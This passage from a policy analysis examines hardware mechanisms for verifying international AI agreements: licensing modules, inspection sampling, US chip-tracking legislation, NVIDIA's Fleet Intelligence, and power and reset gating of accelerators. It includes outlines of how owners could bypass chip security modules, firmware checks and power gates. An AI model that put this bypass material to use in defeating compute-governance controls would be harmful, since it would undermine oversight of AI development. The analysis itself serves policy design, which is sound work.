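On the other hand, the licensing key would be in the owner's building, whereas in Petrie's scheme it stays with the authorizer. If all modules shared one key, breaking into one module would unlock every accelerator in the fleet. Each module would therefore need its own key, which only its own accelerator accepts. A key hardwired into every chip can't create this pairing by itself, but the accelerator could accept a certificate, signed with the regulator's key and renewed regularly, that specifies which module's key to accept.

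The regulator could also keep the licensing key and let the module sign only a report on how the accelerator has been used. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar arrangement for firmware, in which new licences depend on auditors receiving evidence of compliance. An owner who extracted a module's key could then forge reports for one accelerator, but only until the regulator noticed and stopped issuing licences. The drawback is that every accelerator would again depend on regular messages from outside the building.

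Either way, the owner could still try to deceive the module, so the combined design might also need an interlock that gives the module a reliable view of the accelerator's traffic.

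## The case for detecting bypass instead of preventing it, and the case against any off-switch

Interlocks and on-die licence checks are meant to stop an accelerator from working if its owner breaks the rules. A treaty may only need to detect bypass. Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators and usually weeks or months, so a handful of bypassed modules does little harm, and other states may notice a large number in time to respond. Some critics reject off-switches altogether, and a switch that the owner could not bypass would worry them more than a weak one.

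### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how states could check each other's large-scale AI work, by which they mean the use of thousands of accelerators for several months. Each state would declare what it had run. The others would then have to establish that the declared work followed the rules and that no undeclared work took place, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. The paper divides the possible evidence into six layers, each of which could in principle do the whole job alone:

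| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the accelerator | Records of what the chip ran | Insecure chips may need replacement |
| Network taps | Traffic among accelerators | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power draw and similar measurements | Checking the declared work probably takes separate, trusted computers |
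| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals | Third parties can hardly check it |

A network tap intercepts the data that accelerators exchange. Both sides vet the device beforehand, and analysts compare the traffic with the work the owner has declared. Baker and colleagues give flexHEG as an example of this layer of verification, because a module in the data path can intercept the same traffic. But a tap that only collects evidence doesn't need to be able to block traffic.

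An analog sensor doesn't rely on the accelerator to report anything. Suppose, with invented figures, that meters show a data centre drawing 12 megawatts for a month, while its declared work should have needed only 9. The owner would have to explain the other 3 megawatts, which could have run 2,500 accelerators at 1,200 watts each. Inspectors could check the declared work itself by rerunning parts of it on a small cluster that both sides trust.

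The weak point in this example is the 9-megawatt figure. An owner could claim that the permitted work ran inefficiently and secretly use the difference for something else. Verifiers therefore need to know how efficiently a given workload can run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. They also list detecting code and data designed to fool the reruns. For taps, the open problem is showing from the traffic that a cluster ran only the claimed workload.

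An owner can bypass taps and sensors too, but gains less by it. Removing a power meter leaves a gap in the record, which the treaty can define as a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can already count as a sign of cheating.

Several imperfect layers can also be reliable together. If each of the six missed half of all violations, independently of the others, only 1.6 percent of violations would escape all six. In practice the layers are not fully independent, since a loyal staff would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. Baker and colleagues also expect owners to be able to circumvent the on-chip and off-chip layers until research on them progresses substantially. With only the three layers that rely on people, 12.5 percent of violations would escape detection under the same hypothetical assumptions.

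Ansari's tamper-evident standard applies mainly to states. Against companies and well-funded non-state groups, hardware should make bypass more expensive than compliance. Evidence against a state could come from an inspection, from cutting open a chip or from a mismatch with the register of accelerators. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Ansari uses as a model, also accounts for nuclear material, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images. It works with the consent of its member states and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Physical inspection is one of the few mechanisms in Ansari's survey that governments could use today, although it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous.

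### How many modules inspectors have to check

Inspectors don't need to examine every module. Suppose an owner has bypassed a share *f* of them and inspectors choose *n* at random. Each choice lands on an intact module with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of finding at least one bypass is about

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the owner has bypassed 1 percent of the modules and inspectors check 100, their chance of finding at least one bypassed module is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63 percent. If they check 300, it rises to 95 percent. The size of the fleet hardly matters. If the owner has 100,000 accelerators, inspectors would probably expose the cheating by checking only 300, or 0.3 percent of them.

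Small-scale cheating is much harder to find. If the owner has bypassed the module on 0.1 percent of accelerators, 300 inspections have a 26 percent chance of finding one, and inspectors would need about 3,000 to reach 95 percent. That difficulty is tolerable if only large-scale cheating matters under the treaty, because 30 inspections would have a 96 percent chance of catching an owner who bypassed 10 percent.

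The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every bypass they see. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one in 300 inspections, when 1 percent of modules are bypassed, falls from 95 to 78 percent. If a bypassed module looks and behaves exactly like an intact one, they will find nothing however many they check. A tamper-evident enclosure is therefore valuable for detection even if it can't keep anyone out.

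The choice must also be random, and the owner must not have time to prepare. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, criticises the US bill in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* for mentioning only "periodic" audits. An owner who knows the date can move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive.

The most doubtful assumption is that inspectors choose from a list of every accelerator. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's estimate have a known owner. They think further work could trace much of the rest, but would still leave something like a million unaccounted for. Satellite images help find large sites. One automated classifier they cite found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s, but missed every smaller one. A group of 100 H100s fits in a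 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but they don't completely rule out that an owner actively trying to hide one could succeed.

### When detection comes too late

Detection gives other states a reason to act, but it doesn't stop the accelerators. Whether it is enough depends on how quickly the owner can do what the treaty forbids. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training above a fixed amount of computation, with limits between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Assume that an H100 delivers 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak. The time needed to reach each limit is then:

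| Limit on training | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

A covert adversary who has bypassed 1 percent of 100,000 modules can cheat with 1,000 accelerators. It would need more than nine months to exceed a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Inspectors who check 100 modules a month would almost certainly find a bypass in that time, provided the formula's assumptions hold. If the limit were 10<sup>24</sup>, the adversary would need only a month, and the inspectors' chance of finding a bypass would drop to 63 percent.

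An overt adversary uses all 100,000 accelerators. Everyone may know about the breach on the first day, but the state passes the 10<sup>25</sup> limit on the third, before sanctions could have much effect. Only the highest limit would give other governments most of a year to respond, and newer accelerators would shorten all these times. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and do not address the response.

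This is the strongest reason to want gating as well. Even if an overt adversary could defeat a gate after six months of work, the gate would be worthwhile if other states used those months to respond. Against covert cheating under a generous limit, inspections and sensors might work nearly as well with much less hardware.

### Why critics object to any off-switch

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes NVIDIA's position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The security argument for such a position is that an engineer who builds a way to disable an accelerator cannot guarantee that only authorized people will use it. A thief may steal the regulator's key, or an attacker may find a flaw in the firmware. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* applies this concern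 to mandatory security mechanisms in general, including those that only report a chip's location.

Better engineering answers part of this objection but makes another part worse, because an owner who cannot bypass an off-switch also cannot override it if an enemy takes control of it. The enemy could then halt every accelerator in the country, including those that hospitals and banks rely on, whereas a compromised monitor might leak secrets or raise false alarms. A government that fears such a shutdown has a reason to prepare a bypass in advance, even if it intends to keep the treaty.

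Ansari adds that the few states that produce accelerators, chiefly the United States, would hold the power to disable them remotely, and that importing states would resist this. Ansari thinks the technology for remote disablement needs more research and development, but rates the idea as politically speculative.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which NVIDIA belongs, raised more practical objections in March 2026, when it called the chip-tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A former member of Congress makes the commercial case in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after which foreign manufacturers began to advertise satellites without American parts. He expects AI chip buyers to react the same way,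 and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

The claim that tracking chips is infeasible now looks weak. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays Representative Bill Foster's account that NVIDIA's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said they never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm it. Three weeks later the company began demanding tracking from some customers. None of this shows whether anyone can build an off-switch that a state's engineers couldn't defeat.

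The commercial objection is more serious for a rule that one country imposes on its own exports, because a buyer who can get an unrestricted accelerator elsewhere doesn't need to bypass the verification module. A treaty that covered every major producer would remove that option, but it would have to include China.

### Sharing control of the switch

Petrie suggests that several parties sign each licence, to protect against theft or loss of the key. This is also one answer to the fear of sabotage. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. According to Ansari's summary, Petrie and colleagues propose that all or a majority of a chosen group of governments approve each operating licence.

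The number of signatures an accelerator requires determines who can stop it and who can keep it running. Suppose five governments each hold a key. If all five must sign, any one government can stop the accelerator by refusing. If only one must sign, each government can license its own accelerators. If three must sign, a government needs two partners to keep its own accelerators running or to stop a rival's.

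Two rivals on their own have no such middle option. If both must sign, each can stop the other's accelerators, and if one signature is enough, neither is restrained. They would have to accept the mutual threat or bring in other governments that both trust. In a licensing scheme, failing to respond has the same effect as refusing, and Ansari finds no settled answer to what happens when a signatory fails to respond, and no prototype of shared control.

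Shared signatures also protect only against misuse of the official procedure. An attacker can block the delivery of licences, or crash the modules through a flaw in their firmware, without anyone's approval.

A guaranteed minimum speed would limit the damage in these cases too, if it were built into the accelerator so that the module couldn't remove it. An unlicensed accelerator might, for example, keep a tenth of its speed. But a violator would get the same minimum. At a tenth of their speed, 100,000 H100s match 10,000 at full speed and reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 29 days. Reducing the minimum to 1 percent extends this to 290 days, but might leave too little computing power for essential services.

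The guarantee could instead cover certain kinds of work, such as running existing models but not training new ones. The module or the accelerator would then have to tell the two apart. Ansari warns that this may become harder, because developers increasingly improve results by using more computation when they run a model.

### American law in late 2026

The bill the SIA opposed, the *Chip Security Act*, is meant to prevent smuggling rather than to verify a treaty. The U.S. Senate version introduced in May 2025 would have required exported AI chips to have location verification within 180 days of the bill becoming law. It would also have required the Commerce Department to study ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law took to include slowing or disabling them.

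Later versions moved away from that idea. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a page that tracks the House bill, records a committee vote of 42 to 0 for a rewritten text on 26 March 2026. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Under this text, nothing in the section directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing means disabling or restricting a chip outside an approved area.)

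Huizenga's text says that the section is not an instruction to require a kill switch, but it doesn't prohibit anyone from building one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, therefore overstates the text when it says that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". The text also doesn't direct the Secretary to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, and it exempts chips inside the United States, so it provides little basis for gating. It does include a study estimating what it would cost to defeat the security mechanisms at scale, which would be useful for any later scheme.

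Exporters could comply in several ways, including audits, declarations by trusted companies and "ping-based" location checks. Like Rajaraman and colleagues' 5G design, a ping check times a signed reply, here to a server at a known location. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that whatever signed it is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip can delay its reply to appear farther away but cannot appear closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

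By November the Senate's defence bill contained the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), though the Trump administration had not endorsed it. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to keep the Act in the final package. Congress had not yet passed the package.

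On 30 November, before Congress acted, NVIDIA announced that some foreign cloud providers specialising in AI must use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 accelerators, equal to about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program on the customer's servers that reads data from the accelerators and sends it to NVIDIA. On the two newest generations, it also checks cryptographically that the hardware is genuine.

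According to TecnoAndroid, Fleet Intelligence monitors accelerators but does not control whether they run. An owner who deletes the program can still use the accelerators, but the missing reports would be evidence against him. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed penalties or an enforcement procedure, so the consequences for the owner are unclear.

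Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require licences for operating advanced AI chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Each chip would verify its own licence before going online, so the bill, unlike the Chip Security Act, would depend on the chip itself carrying out the check.

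## Can a module outside the chip stop an accelerator not designed for it?

Part of the appeal of a separate module is that, unlike Foster's bill, it might work with chips that have no licence check of their own, including many of the millions already in use. A short argument suggests that it can't if the owner has a good workshop:

1. An accelerator without chip-side cooperation responds only to its inputs: power, a clock signal, a reset signal, firmware and data.
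2. It responds in the same way no matter who supplies them.
3. The owner can supply all of them without the module.
4. The owner can therefore run the accelerator without the module.

The argument in this form is a reconstruction. The closest published statement is Petrie and Aarne's remark that retrofitted hardware may be easier to decouple from the accelerator than integrated hardware, but they don't say that a purely external module cannot work. If the argument is right, a module can stop such an accelerator only by controlling an input that the owner can't get elsewhere.

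### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is hard to dispute because it describes an accelerator with no built-in check. But some real accelerators may not fit that description, since their makers could have included a check that can be switched on later.

The second premise follows from how digital circuits work. At each tick of the clock, an accelerator's output and its next internal state depend on its present state and its inputs:

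output = *f*(state, inputs)

next state = *g*(state, inputs)

Neither formula includes the module. The module can affect the accelerator only by changing its inputs, so an engineer who reproduces the same inputs without the module gets the same results. Even a start signal from the module is an input that the owner can record and replay, unless the accelerator sends a nonce and checks the reply, which would require support built into the chip.

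The formulas assume that the accelerator still works after its module is removed. They don't apply if removal destroys the accelerator, because the owner would then have no working accelerator to supply with power or data.

The third premise depends on engineering, and most of the inputs look obtainable. The data belongs to the owner, the firmware is a file he can copy, and ordinary electronic parts can generate the clock signals. Power is harder to supply, because a 1,200-watt accelerator running at about one volt draws about 1,200 amperes, and the supply has to stay steady as the load changes. But NVIDIA's suppliers solve this problem on every board they make, so a state with an electronics industry could presumably solve it too.

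The argument also doesn't estimate how much time or money a bypass would take. It would hold even if the owner needed a year and a billion dollars to replace the module's functions, and a delay that long might be enough for a treaty.

### Four things the owner might be unable to supply

The obvious thing for the module to hold is a secret, such as the private key that signs licences. This always requires support on the chip, because a secret can't restrict an accelerator that has no way to check whether an answer is correct. How hard the scheme is to defeat depends on where the secret is stored and, as with Petrie's embedded off-switches, on how many circuits do the checking. If every accelerator stores the same secret, an attacker who reads it from one can unlock them all, so Petrie recommends a unique secret for each security block that needs to store one.

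Baker and colleagues are cautious about how well current chips would protect such a check. They write that the makers of most high-performance chips appear to neglect important security practices, such as having leading outside experts attack the design. A maker can sometimes fix faulty firmware with an update, but usually can't fix a flaw in the silicon after manufacture.

A second possibility is to make the module physically inseparable from the accelerator, as a tamper-responsive enclosure tries to do. The accelerator doesn't have to check anything, so this requires no chip-side cooperation and is the only candidate that could in principle work on a chip with no relevant functions. If the module is merely soldered or glued in place, defeating it takes a few hours of skilled repair work and some broken boards. An enclosure that destroys the accelerator when someone tampers with it would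 have to be defeated first, and nobody has reliably estimated how hard that would be for a state.

An accelerator may not be secure even if the chip itself is left intact. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker might exploit weaknesses at the interfaces between the compute chiplets, the memory chiplets and the interposer (the layer that connects them) to take the accelerator apart and reassemble it. A module inside the package that holds these parts would be harder to remove than one on the board, but the manufacturer would have to install it before sale.

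The owner might also need a component that he can't make or buy, and the usual example is high-bandwidth memory. But an accelerator already comes with its memory, so the shortage matters only if bypassing the module destroys the memory or if the memory is built to stop working afterwards. Memory built that way would count as chip-side cooperation, because it is part of the accelerator. A scarce part elsewhere in the rack would not count, but the owner could defeat that arrangement for the price of a substitute, smuggled or salvaged part. Firmware is hard to write but doesn't count as scarce, because one leaked copy could be installed across a whole fleet.

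Finally, other accelerators could block communication with one that has lost its module. This would matter for training large models, which requires more than one accelerator. If the block is built into the accelerators, it requires chip-side cooperation, and the owner has to defeat it on every accelerator he wants to connect. If it is only in their modules, he can remove them all and link the accelerators with ordinary network cards. The block would then hinder a covert adversary who wants to slip a few bypassed accelerators into a cluster that inspectors can see, but not a state that openly converts the whole cluster.

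### Chips that already check their maker's signature

Many accelerators on sale today run only firmware signed by their maker. The maker could therefore release new firmware that also requires a licence, and the existing hardware would protect that requirement without any change to the chip. This is the best counterexample to the claim that a module can't gate an unmodified accelerator.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes how licensing might work. Each licence names one chip and allows it a set number of clock cycles. The licence also has a higher identification number than any the chip has used before, so the owner can't use it twice. When the cycles run out, the chip halts until it receives another licence. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, about a week of continuous use at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

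For this to work, the chip must verify firmware signatures, store some information where the owner can't change it, and have rollback protection, a permanent record of the oldest firmware version it will accept. Without rollback protection, an owner could reinstall firmware from before the licensing rule. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 mentions signature checks and rollback protection, and Petrie infers that the chip also has protected storage, because the version record must be kept somewhere. He roughly estimates that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six.

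Petrie's design has no attached module, but his firmware contains the licence issuer's public key. A manufacturer could put a module's key there instead, or have the firmware accept a certificate for it. The module could then control whether the accelerator runs, without any change to the accelerator's silicon. The numbered argument still holds, because the accelerator's own firmware enforces the module's decision, but the argument covers fewer accelerators than "unmodified" suggests.

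A regulator still can't activate this cooperation alone, because the maker must write and sign the firmware and the owner must then install it. Petrie suggests making the update a legal duty, or a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future chips. None of this would persuade a state that has already decided to break the treaty. But a state that installs the update while it is still cooperating can't simply go back to the old firmware, because the version record only moves forward. The accelerators could also sign statements that they have raised their minimum version, so inspectors would mainly have to worry about undeclared accelerators.

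Storage is a more difficult constraint. Petrie would record used licences in spare bits of the chip's permanent memory, and he guesses that tens or hundreds may be free. An accelerator with 100 spare bits that uses one for each week-long licence would run out in less than two years. Longer licences would save bits but give a treaty-breaker more time. Petrie suggests that the chip could instead put a nonce in each request, which removes the limit. An attached module could answer these requests within moments, even in a building without an internet connection.

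Physical attacks remain the biggest weakness, although Petrie thinks they could require expensive equipment and be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The maker's mistakes could be cheaper to exploit. Any signed release at or above the minimum version will run, so if one release has a flaw that disables licensing, an owner can keep using it on every accelerator whose minimum version hasn't been raised above it.

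An accelerator with a separate security chip may not depend on that chip for secure boot. The H100 brief that Petrie quotes describes a chip called the CEC, which checks the firmware "before permitting the GPU to boot" and so appears to act as an external module that can stop the accelerator. But Lenovo's *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A100 PCIe 4.0 GPU*, a product guide for the previous generation, lists a version of the accelerator without a CEC. That version still has secure boot and rollback protection because the main chip contains a root of trust. It lacks only firmware attestation and the ability to revoke keys.

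So an A100 can work without its external security chip, and the checks that matter most for gating are inside the accelerator. But NVIDIA sold this version without a CEC, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone removed the CEC from a board designed to have one. On the H100, if the minimum firmware version is stored in the CEC instead of the accelerator's own silicon, an owner might be able to replace the CEC and return to the old firmware.

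### Accelerators away from their original boards

Workshops have already supplied some of the inputs in the third premise without NVIDIA's help. The best evidence comes from a gaming card, the GeForce RTX 4090. Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules* reports that Chinese factories move the card's chip to a new board with room for twice as much memory, and the modified cards then sell for AI work. The bare board and cooler cost about $142. Twelve more memory chips at $24 each bring the total to $430, although the technician in the article saved money by taking the extra memory from broken cards. A finished card sells for around $3,320 in China.

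The new board has to power the chip and connect it to its memory and the host computer, so these cards directly test much of the third premise. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* reports that a reviewer took one apart and judged the third-party board well designed, with robust voltage regulators. Similar RTX 4080 cards have appeared on China's second-hand market, but TweakTown cautions that nobody yet knows how stable they are under sustained AI workloads.

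At start-up, the 4090's firmware compares a device number with one stored in the chip, and the technician who converted the card used leaked, modified firmware to make the conversion work. The original product therefore had a modest form of chip-side cooperation, and a leak defeated it for a whole line of cards. Buyers of the new board may not have to find the firmware themselves, because the board described in HotHardware's *Wild GeForce RTX 4090 Mod Upgrades VRAM To 48GB* arrives with it already installed.

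The evidence for data-centre accelerators is thinner. Many H100s come as SXM modules, cards that fit a special socket in large servers. Connatser reports in *You can install Nvidia's fastest AI GPU into a PCIe slot* that a Chinese second-hand listing offered an adapter, priced at about $16, to connect such a card to an ordinary computer. The seller didn't know whether it worked, and Connatser found no sign that anyone was using one. Even a working adapter would replace only the server around the accelerator, and the chip would stay on its original card.

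It would also make large training runs much slower. According to Wccftech's *SXM-To-PCIe Adapter Board Will Let Users Convert NVIDIA's Top H100 AI GPUs*, the adapter converts the connection to PCIe 4.0, which Lenovo rates at 64 gigabytes a second on the A100. An H100 with no other connection would exchange data at about a fourteenth of its NVLink speed. That could be enough to run a model that fits on one accelerator, but it is a serious handicap when training across thousands.

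Repairs are a much larger business. American export controls prevent NVIDIA from servicing banned accelerators in China, so independent workshops do it. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, counts around a dozen firms. One in Shenzhen repairs up to 500 NVIDIA AI chips a month, charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) for each, and has a test room for 256 servers. Another repairs up to 200 a month and charges about a tenth of a chip's original selling price. They mainly repair H100s, but also A100s and other chips, and their work includes diagnosing faults in circuit boards and memory and replacing broken parts.

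At least for the A100 and H100, the repair firms' growth seems inconsistent with NVIDIA's statement to Reuters that using restricted products without its support is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

If bypassing a module cost as much as one of these repairs, an owner could free 100,000 accelerators for $140 million to $280 million. The accelerators themselves would cost over $5 billion, since Reuters reported a price of more than 3 million yuan for a Chinese server with eight B200s, or about $52,000 per accelerator. Time would be more of a constraint than money. At their combined maximum of 700 repairs a month, the two firms would need 12 years, and a state that wanted to finish in six months would need about 24 times their capacity. A government could plausibly train that many technicians, but it would be hard to do quickly.

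Rising prices have since given owners even more reason to keep scarce hardware running. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million.

However, a repair usually returns an accelerator to its original board. No case here involves a chip from the newest racks running on a board that someone else designed without NVIDIA's help. Such a board would have to carry far more power than a gaming card and work with liquid cooling. It would also need scale-up links of several terabytes a second, or the accelerator would lose much of its value for training. Connatser adds that each NVIDIA generation so far has brought a new version of the SXM socket, almost always incompatible with the others, so workshops can't assume that an old adapter will fit.

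In other ways, a state could do more than these cases suggest. The people who converted gaming cards and repaired H100s ran small businesses, while a government could assign hundreds of engineers and might obtain NVIDIA's board designs by espionage. It also might not have to move the chip. If its engineers can disconnect the module and restore the original connections, they can keep the existing board, cooling and fast links.

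### A public attempt to run one without its board

A funded team could try to run a current accelerator without its original board and management controller, and publish the results. It would have to measure useful performance on a real AI workload, since an accelerator that starts but can't reach its normal speed or communicate with others would be of little use. The cost of getting the twentieth unit running would be more informative than the cost of the first, which includes all the research.

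The number of accelerators the team converts also matters. If it converted three and all three worked, the true success rate could be as low as 37 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it converted 20 without a failure, the rate would be at least 86 percent at the same confidence. At the price Reuters reported for B200 servers, 20 accelerators would cost roughly $1 million, excluding engineering.

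The experiment would be most useful before governments commit to a design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would probably take one to three years. That time would be lost if the module turned out to be easy to cut out.

With the maker's help, the team could repeat the attempt on accelerators whose firmware requires licences. Comparing the costs of the two attempts would show how much protection the existing silicon adds. Petrie and colleagues recommend a related study of whether the processors already inside accelerator components are capable and secure enough to serve as guarantee processors after a firmware update. NVIDIA could answer part of this now by disclosing where each accelerator model stores its minimum firmware version and how much permanent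 memory is free.

If a small team got the accelerator running on a replacement board with ordinary firmware, it would be hard to argue that a purely external module could control whether that model runs. A failure would prove less, because a state could spend a hundred times as much, but its cause would still be useful to know. If the board delivered power and data correctly and the accelerator still didn't start, the team would have found an input that the owner can't easily supply.

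## Can control of power and reset signals keep an accelerator off?

An accelerator can't run without electricity, so the simplest way a module could keep one off is by controlling a switch in its power supply. The switch would work on any accelerator, including those already sold, and installing it requires very little knowledge of the chip. How hard it is for a determined owner to bypass the switch depends largely on where it sits along the power path.

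### From the power shelf to the die

According to NVIDIA's documentation page *Hardware*, the 72-accelerator GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts. Eight power shelves, each with six 5.5-kilowatt supplies, convert alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts and feed it to a bus bar, which carries it to eighteen compute trays and nine trays of scale-up switches. Converters in the trays and regulators near each die then lower the voltage to about one volt.

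The Open Compute Project's *OAI-OAM Base Specification r2.0 v0.75* (March 2023) is a public standard that gives more detail on the control signals that accompany the power. The Project is a group of manufacturers and data-centre operators that share hardware designs. The specification defines an accelerator card that draws up to 1,000 watts from a supply of 44 to 59.5 volts and has its own regulators. The contributors include AMD, Intel and Meta but not NVIDIA, whose boards may work differently.

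| Signal | Direction | Function |
|---|---|---|
| HOST_PWRGD | To the card | Switches on the card's regulators |
| MODULE_PWRGD | From the card | Reports that the card's voltages are correct |
| PERST#, WARMRST# | To the card | Hold the card in reset, or restart it |
| PWRBRK#, PWRRDT# | To the card | Reduce its power |
| THERMTRIP# | From the card | Reports dangerous overheating, at which the card shuts down its own power |
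| SMBus | Both | Carries readings and commands to and from the BMC |

When the server's supply voltages are stable, the server raises the HOST_PWRGD signal. The card then starts its regulators and sends MODULE_PWRGD, and at least 100 milliseconds later the server releases the reset. A module that controlled HOST_PWRGD could therefore keep a 1,000-watt accelerator off with a 3.3-volt signal, without switching the accelerator's supply current. If the module controlled the reset instead, the card would have power but could not begin normal work.

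A module could also send commands over the management bus, but this would be less portable. Blocker, Bodner and colleagues write in *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces* that accelerator management is not standardized and that each new design takes significant time and effort to integrate.

### Three places for a power gate

The gate could cut power at the rack's supply, at the input of each board, or at the regulators next to each die. The table compares these options for a GB200 rack. The currents follow from the power and voltage, and the response times are rough estimates.

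| Place | Gates per rack | Power each must switch | Response time | Work of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack feed | 1 on the bus bar, or 8 at the shelves | 120 kW (2,400 amperes), or up to 33 kW | Tens of milliseconds | Minutes for a plug-in part, longer for the bus bar |
| Board input | 36, each for two accelerators | About 3 kW (250 amperes at 12 volts) | A few milliseconds | Removing the tray and reworking its power connections |
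| Regulators next to the die | 72 or more | Up to 1.2 kW (1,200 amperes) | Under a millisecond | Soldering close to the die |

The figure for each board is half of the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate of a compute tray's maximum power, 6.3 kilowatts. A gate at the regulators could signal them to stop, so it wouldn't have to interrupt 1,200 amperes itself.

The rack feed responds most slowly if the gate sits ahead of the power supplies, because they store energy. The shelf in Flex's *Power Shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) uses 18.4-kilowatt supplies, and Flex advertises more than 1,200 joules of storage, enough to run one supply at full load for about 65 milliseconds. None of these delays matters for a treaty that limits training runs lasting weeks. Speed matters only if the same switch also has to act before an intruder reaches the module.

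The difficulty of replacing the gated hardware matters more, and the rack feed is a weak place for a gate because some of its parts are easy to replace. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* lets operators exchange power supplies and their controller while the system runs, but reserves bus bars, whole power shelves and compute trays for trained technicians. It doesn't list regulators, presumably because manufacturers solder them to the boards. According to NVIDIA's *Power Supply Replacement*, a technician can swap a supply in a GB200 rack as long as four of the eight shelves are healthy. If each shelf had its own gate, a treaty-breaker could therefore restore full power by bypassing only four of them, which together deliver 132 kilowatts.

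A gate at the rack feed might also become obsolete soon. NVIDIA plans to replace the roughly 50-volt bus bar with 800-volt distribution as racks grow beyond 200 kilowatts. A gate for the new system would carry about a sixteenth of the current for the same power, but regulators would have to repeat the design and certification.

### Lower limits instead of a complete cut

A module can penalise an accelerator's owner by reducing the accelerator's power instead of turning it off. In the Open Compute Project's specification, two PWRRDT# lines select normal power or one of three reduced levels, and each manufacturer defines those levels. A separate line, PWRBRK#, triggers an emergency reduction. Under the specification, the manufacturer should also provide software for setting a power cap.

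These controls are easier to escape than HOST_PWRGD. The PWRRDT# lines default to normal power, so an owner who disconnects the module may get full power back without doing anything else, whereas a card that receives no HOST_PWRGD signal stays off. The power cap has another weakness, since the owner runs the software that sets it.

Lower power also slows a chip less than one might expect. The power a digital circuit uses for switching is roughly proportional to the square of its voltage times its clock frequency:

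power ∝ voltage<sup>2</sup> × frequency

If an accelerator's voltage falls in proportion to its clock frequency, its power is proportional to the cube of the frequency. Halving the power then leaves 79 percent of the speed, and halving the speed requires cutting power to an eighth. Real accelerators don't follow this rule exactly, because their voltage can't fall indefinitely and their memory needs power too. Still, a treaty that aimed to halve an owner's computing capacity would have to set the power limit far below half of normal power.

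Mistakes do less harm with a reduced limit than with a shutdown. In a large training run, accelerators depend on each other's results, so one that stops can halt thousands of others. Developers save the state of the run at intervals and restart from the last saved copy. Suppose a run uses 10,000 accelerators, saves its state every hour and takes 15 minutes to restart (invented figures). A false shutdown then wastes an average of 30 minutes of work plus the 15-minute restart, or 7,500 accelerator-hours.

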